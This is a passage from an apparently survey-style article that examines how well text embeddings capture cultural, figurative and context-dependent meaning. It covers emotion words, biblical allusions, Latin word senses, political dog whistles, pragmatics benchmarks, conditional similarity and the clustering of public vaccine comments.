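Each score is the best of four runs, with 10, 30, 50 or all available training examples. Scores usually peaked with all of them, which for Azerbaijani means about 520 sentences, so these are not purely few-example results. The perfect score in Uzbek is based on about eight test sentences. The screening also removed sentences that used an idiom literally, so a model could succeed by recognising fixed phrases without telling figurative use from literal use.

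### Emotion words and the pull of English

Words that are dictionary translations of each other can be used differently in different cultures. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, point out that where an English speaker would say "I feel frustrated", a Chinese speaker may not choose the direct translation. They used 271 emotions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese to test whether multilingual vectors preserve such differences.

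The researchers used the multilingual model XLM-R and a separate model for each language. Vectors from different models are not directly comparable, so the researchers compared patterns of distances. They embedded phrases such as "I feel joy" and, for each emotion, listed its distances to the others. They then correlated each list with the corresponding list from another model or language, and averaged the correlations. A high average means the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly.

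| Language | Own model compared with XLM-R | Compared with English, separate models | Compared with English, within XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | | |
| Spanish | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The other languages resemble English much more in XLM-R than in their own models. English has a similar layout in its own model and in XLM-R, while the other languages do not, which suggests that they moved towards English rather than the reverse.

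But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the separate models also differ in their training data, whereas XLM-R produces both layouts itself. The phrases in the other languages were machine-translated, although native speakers checked some of them.

A common way to build multilingual sentence embeddings is to train a model to give a translated sentence the same vector as the English original, so any cultural difference between the two counts as an error. When Havaldar and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one that was not, the layouts of their embeddings correlated at 0.48 for English but only 0.10 for Chinese.

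Their most direct test of cultural knowledge was inconclusive. Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. The researchers placed "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" in both languages on two axes, one for pleasantness and one for intensity. As they predicted, the pride sentence was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and the shame sentence was slightly less pleasant. They also predicted that the pride sentence would be more intense in English, but it was not. One sentence per emotion in each language is too little to show whether the vectors contain the cultural difference.

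### Finding the source of an allusion

Scholars have documented many literary allusions, so researchers can test whether a search finds the source. Shared words are useful evidence because readers often recognise an allusion by its echo of the original's wording. But allusions in the sermons of Bernard of Clairvaux, a medieval abbot, share on average only 6% of their word forms with the biblical source, according to *On the Feasibility of Automated Detection of Allusive Text Reuse* (2019).

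In *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales*, Kovács, Conroy and colleagues (2026) took 189 references from the notes to a scholarly edition. For each passage from Blixen, a system had to find the source among 31,170 Bible verses. The passages had a median length of seven words, and one was the single word "Morderengel" ("murder angel"). They measured recall at ten, which here is roughly the share of references whose source appears in the first ten results.

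BM25, the word-matching baseline, scored 0.365 after the researchers normalised the text, and it found every direct quotation. The best embedding model without special training scored 0.360, but it did better than BM25 on allusions. The researchers fine-tuned a Danish embedding model on some of the references and tested it on others. Its score rose from 0.265 to 0.508 overall, and from 0.138 to 0.339 on allusions.

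Fine-tuning on so few examples is very unlikely to have taught the model the Bible, and probably changed how the model used information it already contained. It may also have taught the model which verses Blixen favoured, since Genesis 1:1 alone is the source of 13 references. The scores also understate what the model found. A literary scholar examined 30 of its top-ranked results that counted as errors and judged seven to be meaningful references that the edition had missed.

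Word matching outperformed sentence embeddings in a test on Latin texts. *Loci Similes* (Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 references by later authors, such as the Church Father Jerome, to earlier ones, such as Virgil. BM25, a word-matching method, achieved a recall at ten of 68% for near-verbatim references and 12% for allusions, compared with 50% and 8% for the best fine-tuned sentence embedding model.

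BM25 can lead on allusions because an allusion may share one rare word with its source, and BM25 gives rare words a high weight. Schelb and colleagues define allusions by low word overlap, but their definition only rules out two matching words close together. The collection also favours word matching to some extent, since 275 of the references came from a search for shared words.

Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, recovered 62 of 115 documented biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels. Cameron's system combined embeddings with a search for rare shared words and used a language model to review the candidates, so the result does not show how much the embeddings contributed.

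A model can also find an allusion's source without representing what the allusion means. A search could connect "the worm that never dies" to the right verse through the word "worm" alone. None of these studies tests the meaning, which would require checking whether the phrase lies closer to "endless torment" than to "a long-lived worm".

### The Latin labyrinth

A cultural reference can turn into an ordinary word with several meanings. The Latin word *labyrinthus* goes back to the Minotaur's maze, but later authors also used it for moral confusion, the complexity of nature and part of the inner ear. In *Embedded in the Labyrinth*, Kaše, Lang and Pavlas tested whether vectors can distinguish these uses. A language model sorted every occurrence of the word in a large Latin corpus into six categories, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict the category.

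The number of vector variants is 64 in the abstract but 82 in the methods section. Some variants were token vectors of *labyrinthus* from XLM-R or Latin BERT. Others recorded how strongly the models' attention connected *labyrinthus* to each nearby word. As a baseline, the researchers counted the nearby words.

The best classifier combined all three kinds of information and reached an average F1 of 0.68. Word counts alone did better than most token vectors or attention vectors alone, partly because the instructions to the labelling model listed typical words for several categories, such as *cochlea* for the ear and *error* for confusion. This gave word counts an advantage in predicting those labels.

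The researchers also labelled 100 occurrences by hand. The classifiers recognised the anatomical sense most reliably in this set, but often confused the myth and literal mazes with the metaphorical uses. The anatomical sense has a distinctive topic and vocabulary, so it is also the easiest to recognise without understanding how the word is used. As with the metaphor probes, the classifiers used vectors of one word in a known position, not sentence embeddings.

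### Coded political phrases

A dog whistle has two meanings at the same time, whereas the meaning of *labyrinthus* varied over centuries. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), whose tests concern text-generating models, gives "cosmopolitan" as an example. An in-group understands it as a reference to Jews, while others take it literally, so the speaker can deny the hidden meaning.

In *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT*, Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,000 people in Sweden about five suspected dog whistles. Participants saw each dog whistle in a sentence and replaced it with what they thought it really meant. In "The Swedish unions are controlled by globalists", for example, one person might replace "globalists" with "communists" and another with "people concerned with international affairs". Annotators marked which replacements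 showed the in-group meaning, and the researchers embedded the rewritten sentences with a Swedish Sentence-BERT model.

A linear classifier separated the two kinds of reply well, with F1 scores from 0.85 for "remigration" to 0.98 for "enrich", an ironic reference to immigrants. K-means clustering, which uses no labels, did not reliably find the same groups. The vectors therefore contained the distinction, but for most of the phrases it was too weak to determine the clusters.

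However, this result concerns the replies, not the coded sentences. Once a participant has replaced "globalists" with "communists", the hidden meaning is in the text. A classifier may need only words like these, and the study has no lexical baseline to rule this out.

Embeddings may be better at tracking how a phrase is used across many posts. Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues (2024), in *Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods*, followed four Swedish dog whistles on the discussion forum Flashback from 2000 to 2022. For each year $t$, they averaged the vectors of the sentences containing a phrase to get $w_t$. They also averaged the vectors of the survey replies with the in-group meaning ($I$) and of those with the out-group meaning ($O$), and calculated

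$$\text{in-group share} = \frac{\cos(w_t, I)}{\cos(w_t, I) + \cos(w_t, O)}$$

They then tested whether changes in this share explained how far a phrase's vector moved from one year to the next. These changes and word frequency together explained 81% of the variation in movement for Sentence-BERT vectors, compared with 43% for BERT and 7% to 25% for static word vectors.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities come from the same yearly vectors. If a phrase's vector stays still, its in-group share can't change either, so some of the relationship is built in. A phrase's vector can also move because people discuss it alongside new topics, a risk that Boholm and colleagues acknowledge.

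Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, used a similar measure to compare Flashback with a milder forum about family life. They found only partial support for a one-way pattern, in which changes on Flashback helped to predict later changes on the family forum but not the reverse. One of the three phrases, "globalist", appeared only 122 times on the family forum between 2010 and 2024, so the researchers had to fill in values for some periods.

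Finding new dog whistles is harder still. Sasse and colleagues gave systems a list of known dog whistles and measured how well the systems found others in three collections of posts. The F0.5 score they used runs from 0 to 100 and penalises false alarms more than misses. Methods that looked for words with vectors similar to those of known dog whistles, or for words that a language model would put in their place, scored below 6 on all three collections.

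The researchers' own system embeds whole posts and, for each one that contains a known dog whistle, retrieves the nearest neighbour. Other models then pick out suspicious phrases from those neighbours, so the system's scores do not measure the embeddings alone. It scored 23 on Reddit posts chosen because each contained a dog whistle, but less than 6 on more ordinary collections from Gab and Twitter. The embeddings help by finding posts on similar topics, which works best when a code appears mainly in one kind of discussion. The systems missed "Federal Reserve" and "New York Elite", which the researchers attribute to people using these phrases in varied contexts.

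## Remarks whose meaning depends on the situation

"Nice work" is usually praise, but it is probably ironic when someone says it to a waiter who has just dropped a tray of glasses. An embedding model that receives only those two words computes the same vector in both situations.

### The limit when the input is only the remark

Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who say "Nice work" mean it and the other 30 are being ironic. A classifier that uses only the sentence's vector must give the same answer all 100 times, because the vector is the same each time. Its best answer is "sincere", which is right 70 times, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. More dimensions, more training data or a better classifier can't raise that limit.

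In general, let $f(t)$ be the vector of text $t$, and let $g$ be any rule that guesses the intended meaning $y$ from that vector. Then

$$\text{accuracy of } g(f(t)) \;\le\; \sum_t P(t)\,\max_y P(y \mid t)$$

where $P(t)$ is how often the text occurs and $P(y \mid t)$ is how often it has the meaning $y$. If half the items in a test were "Nice work" and the other half had only one possible meaning, the limit would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1, or 85%.

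A person who sees only the words faces the same limit, because the information about the situation is missing. A vector could still record that a remark is ironic, say, 30% of the time, which would help a program flag it as uncertain, but it couldn't show which uses are ironic. The distances from "Nice work" to "You did that well" and to "You made a mess of that" are also fixed, although "Nice work" should be near the first sentence in some situations and near the second in others.

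Suppose the input also states what has just happened. Of the 100 uses, 68 follow a success, and 66 of those are sincere. The other 32 follow a mishap, and 28 of those are ironic. A rule that labels every use after a success as sincere and every use after a mishap as ironic is right 94 times. Extra context never lowers the limit on accuracy, because a rule can ignore it, and if the context fully determines the meaning, the limit rises to 100%.

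A higher input limit doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because the model may not use the extra context. If people can work out the meaning from the same input but the model's vector doesn't reflect it, the problem is in the model's training or pooling.

### Seven datasets on three levels

The broadest test of implied meaning in embeddings is the pilot study by Sun and colleagues, who sorted their seven datasets into three levels of meaning. At the level of the utterance, a listener infers what a remark implies or takes for granted. The speaker level concerns stance, which they divide into evaluation (how good or bad the speaker considers something), alignment (whose side the speaker takes) and investment (how committed the speaker is). At the level of society, a form such as "workin'" instead of "working" can signal class, region or group membership. The levels are a loose way of organising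 examples, so a sarcastic post about a politician could belong to more than one.

The three utterance-level datasets come from *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 14 multiple-choice tasks originally built for language models. Ten concern implicature, two concern presupposition, and two concern reference (what words such as "here" or "she" refer to). In one task, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday. One asks whether the other has made dinner plans, and the other replies, "I have reservations at the new French place." The system has to decide whether this means yes, no, yes with conditions, or something else. The input includes the question and the setting, so missing context doesn't explain failures on this task.

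The speaker-level dataset, P-Stance, contains posts that support or oppose Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders. The other three datasets are at the level of society. Implicit Hate Speech has labels for whether a post is hateful, what kind of hate it expresses and whom it targets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has five yes-or-no questions, including whether a post is offensive and whether its author meant to offend. The last dataset has labels for the political leaning of news articles.

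None of these datasets was designed for embeddings, so Sun and colleagues converted them in three ways:

- For eight of the PUB tasks and all the speaker-level and society-level data, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors, following the procedure of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests.
- For five PUB tasks, they embedded the text with its question, embedded each possible answer separately, and chose the answer with the highest similarity.
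- For the remaining PUB task, which asks whether two speakers agree, they used the similarity between the two remarks.

The lexical baseline represents each text by the tokens it contains and goes through the same procedures. A random predictor assigns labels in proportion to how often they occur. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Random | Lexical baseline | Eight encoder models | Best of all 14 models |
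|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 48.5 | 56.5 | 61.7–72.1 | 80.3 |
| Presupposition | 54.1 | 75.3 | 72.8–81.5 | 87.7 |
| Reference | 38.8 | 48.2 | 55.7–62.9 | 70.4 |
| Stance | 51.3 | 73.4 | 72.9–76.7 | 83.7 |
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5 | 59.6 | 59.5–64.2 | 67.1 |
| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 81.6–84.0 | 85.4 |
| Political leaning | 34.5 | 41.6 | 47.9–54.4 | 71.5 |
| Average | 44.8 | 62.2 | 64.8–69.8 | 75.2 |

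The three LLM-based models averaged between 73.5% and 75.2%, and OpenAI's two models averaged 71.5% and 75.0%. Linq-Mistral scored highest on all three utterance-level datasets, OpenAI's larger model on stance, hate speech and social bias, and E5-Mistral on political leaning.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't cover Qwen3 Embedding or EmbeddingGemma 2. The LLM-based models have more than 7 billion parameters and the encoders at most 435 million, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of model type. Sun and colleagues ran every open model with default settings and no tailored prompts, although some accept instructions.

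### Whether the gains are marginal

Sun and colleagues write that even the best models achieve only "marginal" gains over the lexical baseline. That describes the encoder models, which gained between 2.6 and 7.6 points on average, but not the best LLM-based model, which gained 13 points, removing about a third of the baseline's errors. On implicature, the best model removed more than half of the errors, raising accuracy from 56.5% to 80.3%. On political leaning, the gain was 30 points. "Marginal" is more accurate for implicit hate speech, where the best model gained 7.5 points, and for social bias, where it gained 4.7.

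To judge these results fairly, we also need to know how much the same models gain over the baseline on ordinary tests. Sun and colleagues compared their results with MTEB's classification tasks and found much larger gains there. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) reports results for other kinds of test, using the same type of lexical baseline and including AnglE, one of the eight encoders. Because the tests use different scales, the last column below gives AnglE's gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

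| Test | Lexical baseline | AnglE | Share of the distance gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence similarity | 56.2 | 85.9 | 68% |
| Retrieval | 24.0 | 60.0 | 47% |
| Clustering | 10.6 | 42.1 | 35% |
| Implied meaning, five PUB tasks scored by the closest answer | 43.8 | 61.7 | 32% |
| Implied meaning, average of all seven datasets | 62.2 | 67.9 | 15% |

AnglE's gain over the word-count baseline was smaller on implied meaning than on any of the ordinary tests. But much of the difference disappears when we compare only tasks scored, like the ordinary tests, by distances between vectors and without a trained classifier. On the eight PUB tasks with a trained classifier, the baseline averaged 67.8% and AnglE 75.0%. A classifier trained on word counts can learn which words go with which label, which makes the baseline harder to beat. The small average gain is therefore due both to how Sun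 and colleagues scored most of the tasks and to the difficulty of implied meaning.

### What the trained classifiers measure

Like the earlier probes, these classifiers can succeed without the vectors representing the implied meaning.

One PUB task asks whether one sentence follows from another that carries an implicature. A classifier using word counts scored 86.0%, higher than nine of the 14 embedding models. But when Sravanthi and colleagues gave 100 of these questions to three people, the people's answers matched the labels only moderately, with a correlation of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Unlike these people, the classifiers had training examples, from which they probably learned the rules behind this dataset's labels, which differ somewhat from the inferences ordinary readers draw.

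Another task is to judge whether an assumption about a conversation is valid. For example, when a hotel guest complains of being "knee-deep in cockroaches", it is valid to assume that the room is dirty. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 85.2%, almost certainly because their classifiers gave the more common answer every time. The lexical baseline scored 83.6%, so the high scores on this task are not evidence that the vectors represent presuppositions.

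The labels in the hate speech data may hide the effect of the limit for isolated remarks, which one might expect to matter most here because a system gets each post without its author, audience or thread. If annotators judged each post from its text alone, the labels reflect what a reader would infer from the text, not what the author meant in that situation. A system could then match every label and still be wrong about what many authors meant. To measure the limit, researchers would need the same words with different labels in different situations.

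Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a simple classifier can miss information that the vectors encode in a more complicated form, as happened with Deng's paraphrases.

### Sarcasm, metaphor and misleading hints

Six of the 14 PUB tasks involve figurative language, and one of them tests sarcasm. In that task, one speaker makes a statement, and a second says yes or "true" and then adds a figurative comment that either agrees or disagrees. If the first speaker calls a book a quick, entertaining read, the reply "Reading the book is a fun little jog" is sincere agreement. People's answers correlated with the labels at 0.94, so the text contains nearly everything a reader needs to tell sincere agreement from sarcasm.

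The lexical baseline was right only 12.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so its errors must have had a systematic cause. The task is based on a dataset of pairs of figurative sentences with nearly the same wording and opposite meanings. The cause was probably that one sentence of a pair was often in the training data and the other in the test data. "Reading the book is a long uphill march" would share most of its words with the sentence about the jog, so a classifier that counts words would give it the wrong label.

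The eight encoders also scored below chance, at 33% to 43%, which suggests that shared wording misled them in the same way. The three LLM-based models scored 63% to 69%, so their vectors must reflect some of the difference between a jog and a march, though far less reliably than people's answers do.

The task closest to the test suggested earlier for "Her lawyer is a shark" gives a figurative sentence and two literal ones, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. A model must place "The ex-slave tasted freedom shortly before she died" closer to a sentence saying that she experienced freedom than to one saying that she died before she got it. A word-overlap baseline scored 50.4%, close to chance, while the encoders scored 60% to 78% and Linq-Mistral reached 88.6%. This is some of the best evidence that the distances themselves can reflect figurative meaning, but it is weaker than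 it looks because the wrong answer contradicts the figurative sentence instead of taking it literally. A model might sometimes succeed by matching a hopeful sentence with a hopeful paraphrase.

Two other versions of this task add a hint to the input. A positive hint explains why the right answer is right, and a contrastive hint explains why the wrong answer is wrong.

| Model | No hint | Positive hint | Contrastive hint |
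|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 50.4 | 74.7 | 32.7 |
| GIST-Large, an encoder | 78.0 | 88.5 | 61.5 |
| GTE-Qwen, LLM-based | 69.0 | 82.7 | 48.5 |
| Linq-Mistral, LLM-based | 88.6 | 94.5 | 61.4 |

The contrastive hint lowered Linq-Mistral's accuracy by 27 points, while people's accuracy varied by only about 1 point between versions of the task. An explanation of why an answer is wrong has to mention what that answer says, which moves the vector of the whole input closer to the wrong answer. Adding context can therefore make an embedding worse even when it makes the meaning clearer.

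In another task, the system reads a conversation and picks the implied meaning of the last answer from four options. The baseline scored 29.3%. Only four of the 14 models exceeded 50%, and the best, OpenAI's smaller model, scored 56.0%. Length may cause a similar problem here, because the vector has to represent the entire conversation while each option concerns only the final line.

The last figurative task uses metonymy. Given "The chisel sculpted the masterpiece", the system has to pick the sculptor from four options. The baseline scored 31.9%, the encoders 43% to 54% and the LLM-based models 58% to 67%.

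A pair of tasks without figurative language helps show where embeddings fail. Both tasks are to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no, but the second also provides the implied meaning in plain words. Adding this statement raised Sentence-BERT's accuracy from 72.4% to 83.1%, but made almost no difference to the LLM-based models, which scored 87% to 89% without it and 86% to 89% with it. The larger models' vectors apparently already contained most of what the statement could add, unlike Sentence-BERT's.

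### Similarity in a stated respect

The PUB tasks differ in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of context. A cleaner test keeps two sentences fixed and changes only the aspect being compared. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) call this conditional similarity in *C-STS*. In one of their pairs, one sentence describes a large green ball bouncing on the street and the other describes someone buying a small green avocado. The sentences are similar in "the color of the object" but dissimilar in "the size of the object".

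They describe ordinary similarity as a weighted sum over such conditions:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1, s_2) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}(s_1, s_2), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}$ is the similarity under condition $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the importance a rater gives to that condition. Raters don't state their weights and may choose different ones, so their overall ratings differ. Stating a condition gives it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

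The dataset has 18,908 items, each with two image captions, a condition and a human rating from 1 to 5. Annotators wrote two conditions for every pair of captions, one that makes them similar and one that makes them different. A model that ignores the condition gives a pair the same score under both conditions. If every pair had one rating of 5 and one of 1, these scores would have zero correlation with the ratings. The limit on "Nice work" also applies here, except that the model is missing the condition rather than the situation.

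Adding the condition to the input was not enough for the encoders of the time. Deshpande and colleagues tested five encoders this way without further training and got Spearman correlations (times 100) between −1.8 and 1.9. One of them, a large SimCSE model, scored 88.1 on ordinary similarity. Fine-tuning on the new data raised its score on conditional similarity to 47.5. GPT-4, which received both sentences and the condition together, reached only 43.6.

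Part of the problem was the data. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, relabelled the 2,834 validation items and disagreed with 55% of the original ratings. Some conditions didn't suit a five-point scale, such as the number of people, which is either the same in both sentences or not. Others depended on information missing from the captions, such as the color of an animal when one caption mentioned only "a cat". On the new labels, GPT-4 scored 64.2.

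Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned SimCSE with and without the condition. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing Condition*, made a similar comparison without training on the task. They prompted a Llama 3 model to express a text in one word, with or without a stated condition, and used the vector of the last token before the answer as the text's embedding.

| Model | Labels | Without the condition | With the condition |
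|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE base, fine-tuned | Relabelled | −0.4 | 49.6 |
| SimCSE large, fine-tuned | Relabelled | 4.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, no task training | Original | 3.2 | 36.2 |

All three models scored close to zero without the condition, as expected from the argument about missing information, but their scores ranged widely with it. Those differences depend on the models, their training and the quality of the labels.

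Even with a condition, the vectors kept much of their general content. Cheng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.763 between conditional and unconditional vectors on a set of tweets about emotions. They tried to remove the shared part inside the model by computing the last token's vector with the condition hidden and subtracting that vector. This raised the score only from 36.2 to 37.9. E5-Mistral and GTE-Qwen, two of the models in the pilot study, scored 34.8 and 33.5.

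In another experiment, Tu and colleagues turned each condition into a question, had GPT-3.5 answer it from each sentence, and embedded the answers instead of the sentences. The large SimCSE model then scored 54.7 without fine-tuning, compared with 1.0 when it embedded the sentences and the condition directly. The encoder had failed to extract information that was in the sentences. The wording of the answers still caused errors. For example, "No meat" and "Meat included" had similar vectors.

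### Information that carries too little weight

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) revised the dataset in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, using GPT-4o to rewrite unclear conditions. They then averaged the original ratings of 14,176 items with new ones from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They judged 23% of the original human ratings in a sample of 300 to be inaccurate. When the training and test data both used the rewritten conditions, training on the new ratings raised a model's score from 69.4 to 73.9 on a test set that people had relabelled.

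The same three researchers used this data in *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) to test whether embeddings contain conditional information that cosine similarity misses. They embedded the condition with the sentence as context, then subtracted the vector of the condition alone, because the phrase "color of the dress" adds the same content to both vectors whatever color the dresses are. For NV-Embed, an LLM-based model, encoding the sentence with the condition as context gave a correlation of 22.1. Encoding the condition with the sentence as context gave 33.9, and the subtraction raised this to 37.6.

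Next, the researchers left the embedding models unchanged and trained a small network to convert their output into new vectors of 512 numbers. The table compares cosine similarity before and after this step. A linear network can only reweight and mix the original numbers, while a nonlinear one can also recover more complicated patterns.

| Model | Before training | Linear network | Nonlinear network |
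|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed, LLM-based | 37.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral, LLM-based | 20.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| SimCSE base, encoder | 7.1 | 42.2 | 61.5 |

For NV-Embed, reweighting alone recovered nearly everything that the nonlinear network did. The information was in its vectors, but had too little weight to determine the cosine similarity. In SimCSE, a good part of the information was in a form that reweighting couldn't recover. The nonlinear network raised the score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer model, from 24.6 to 71.6, and fine-tuning the model itself raised it to 79.9.

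For example, two captions describe women playing tennis, one in an orange dress and the other in a gray uniform. NV-Embed's original vectors gave the captions a similarity of 0.48 for the color of the dress and 0.62 for the name of the game. Training lowered the first score to 0.25 and raised the second to 0.97.

The network may have learned some of this from regularities in the data. Conditions of the form "number of" and "type of" make up about a third of the original dataset, and some sentences and conditions appear in both its training and test sets. Scores on the revised labels can't be compared directly with scores on the original labels.

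The captions are literal, so these results concern plain facts such as colors and numbers. A similar test for remarks would pair "Nice work" first with a successful talk and then with a dropped tray, and check whether its vector moved from "You did that well" towards "You made a mess of that".

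## Clustering: what groups form when no labels are given

A search query or a classifier's labelled examples indicate which differences between texts matter. A clustering algorithm has only the distances between vectors, so its groups reflect whichever differences are largest. Clustering is therefore a stricter test than search or classification of what dominates a vector space.

The user of k-means first chooses the number of groups, $K$. The algorithm starts with $K$ points as centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts, reassigns the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step ever increases the total squared distance

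$$\sum_{h=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x \in C_h} \|x - \mu_h\|^2$$

where $C_h$ is the set of vectors in group $h$ and $\mu_h$ is their average. Every text goes into exactly one group, even if it makes two unrelated points.

The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to the other texts in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

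$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for a whole clustering is the average over all texts. It is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap, and a text has a negative score if it is closer to another group than to its own. In the earlier example of medical and farming texts, grouping by topic scores 0.90 and grouping by literal or figurative use scores −0.45. The score therefore measures how well a grouping fits the vectors, whether or not that grouping is useful. Raising $K$ to four would make k-means separate the two medical texts, but it still wouldn't put the two figurative texts together.

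### Public comments on a vaccine

*Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations* (Hoyle, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) tests whether writing out the implied meaning of texts gives better clusters. It uses 10,000 of the roughly 130,000 replies to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 request for comments on authorising COVID-19 vaccines for children. Many of the comments are long and colloquial, and many rest on false beliefs about the vaccine.

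An OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, turned each comment into short statements of what it said or implied, producing 27,848 statements, just under three per comment. The prompts contained examples that the researchers had written from seven real comments. One of these comments objects to treating people as "guinea pigs". The statements for it include "The covid vaccine is experimental" and a claim that its use in children violates human rights. They don't contain the idiom, so the embedding model no longer has to interpret it.

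For comparison, the researchers also clustered the whole comments and their 45,000 individual sentences. They embedded all three versions with all-mpnet-base-v2, a Sentence-BERT-type encoder. The table gives silhouette scores for 10,000 texts of each kind.

| Number of groups | Whole comments | Sentences | Written statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.090 |
| 25 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.096 |
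| 50 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.114 |

The statements formed the most distinct groups, and two other standard measures gave the same result. But all the scores are close to zero. A silhouette of 0.114 means that a typical text is roughly 11% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group.

Twenty people then each reviewed ten of the 45 groups in the three 15-group versions. For each group, they read four texts, wrote a label and rated how related the texts were. They then saw two more texts, one from the same group and one from outside it, and chose the one they thought belonged.

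The whole comments were rated the most related, but people identified the right text significantly more often for the written statements than for comments or sentences. All the comments are about vaccinating children and many repeat the same complaints, so almost any four of them look related. Raters were told to disregard the common topic, but this apparently didn't remove the effect. Choosing between two texts is a better test because people can succeed only if a group differs from the others. People also took over 50% longer to review groups of comments.

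Some groups of statements matched themes that experts had found in Polish Facebook comments, such as inadequate testing and distrust of government. Two people used "natural immunity" in their labels for one group of statements, but nobody used it for a group of comments or sentences. The prompts may have contributed to this match, since they included the example statement "Young children have strong immune systems."

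### Better for arguments, worse for ordinary similarity

Hoyle and colleagues also tested the method on pairs of texts that people had rated for similarity. They joined each text's vector end to end with the average vector of its statements, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. In the first three datasets below, the ratings were for whether the two texts make similar arguments. The figures are Spearman correlations times 100.

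| Dataset | Original text | With explicit statements | With implied statements | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument Facets | 54.0 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| BWS arguments | 53.7 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| UKP arguments | 50.0 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Twitter similarity | 69.1 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| SICK-R | 80.6 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| STS-B | 83.4 | 81.3 | 77.6 | 81.8 |

Every version of the method worked better than the original text for arguments, but the implied statements lowered scores on SICK-R and STS-B, two ordinary similarity tests, by 5 to 6 points. For example, the model turned "A person is mixing a pot of rice" into "The person is preparing food." The inference is correct but removes details that these tests compare. Deng's retrained models showed a similar trade-off.

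On two of the three argument datasets, explicit statements helped slightly more than implied ones, so the gain doesn't come entirely from adding what the speaker left unsaid. But the distinction between the two kinds is unclear in these datasets, where people judged explicit and implied statements about equally plausible.

### How much of the gain comes from simpler text

Each written statement makes one point, while a comment may make several. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, show why this matters. Suppose a text's vector is the average of $k$ sentence vectors of length 1, and the average cosine similarity between different sentences is $c$. The average cosine similarity between the text and its own sentences is then

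$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-c)}$$

For four sentences, the formula gives 0.92 when $c = 0.8$ but only 0.63 when $c = 0.2$. The vector of a comment that mixes several arguments is therefore not very close to any of them. Real models process the whole text together, so the formula is only approximate. Still, on scientific papers, the vectors of texts with more varied sentences were further from the vectors of those sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

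Splitting the comments into sentences barely helped, although it should have. At 15 groups, sentences had a lower silhouette than whole comments, and people did not do significantly better on the membership test. Splitting may have removed context that the sentences needed. One comment contains the words "This is wrong", and it is unclear what "this" refers to without the sentence before. The language model had the full comment when it wrote its statements, so it could name what "this" referred to.

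Shorter text alone is also an unlikely explanation. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) tested 20,000 Reddit comments cut to lengths between 10 and 150 words. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the model used on the vaccine comments, the average similarity between comments stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With BGE, another embedding model, it rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. A similar clustering study with BGE could therefore be much more sensitive to length.

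The simpler and more uniform wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. One language model wrote all the statements in the style of the same examples, so it probably expressed similar opinions in similar words, which alone would bring their vectors together. In a separate check on five datasets, annotators judged 85% to 93% of the model's statements to be at least "probably" reasonable inferences. But they found new information in only 40% of the implied statements and 7% of the explicit ones, so much of what k-means grouped was plain restatement. To isolate the effect of implied meaning, researchers would also have to cluster paraphrases that use the same plain style but add no new information.

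In *Tell, Don't Show*, Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind on literary passages, but instead of clustering embeddings they used a topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur in the same texts. They had four small language models describe, summarise or paraphrase each passage. Crowdworkers then judged whether the main topic found in a set of passages matched the theme that readers or study guides had assigned to those passages.

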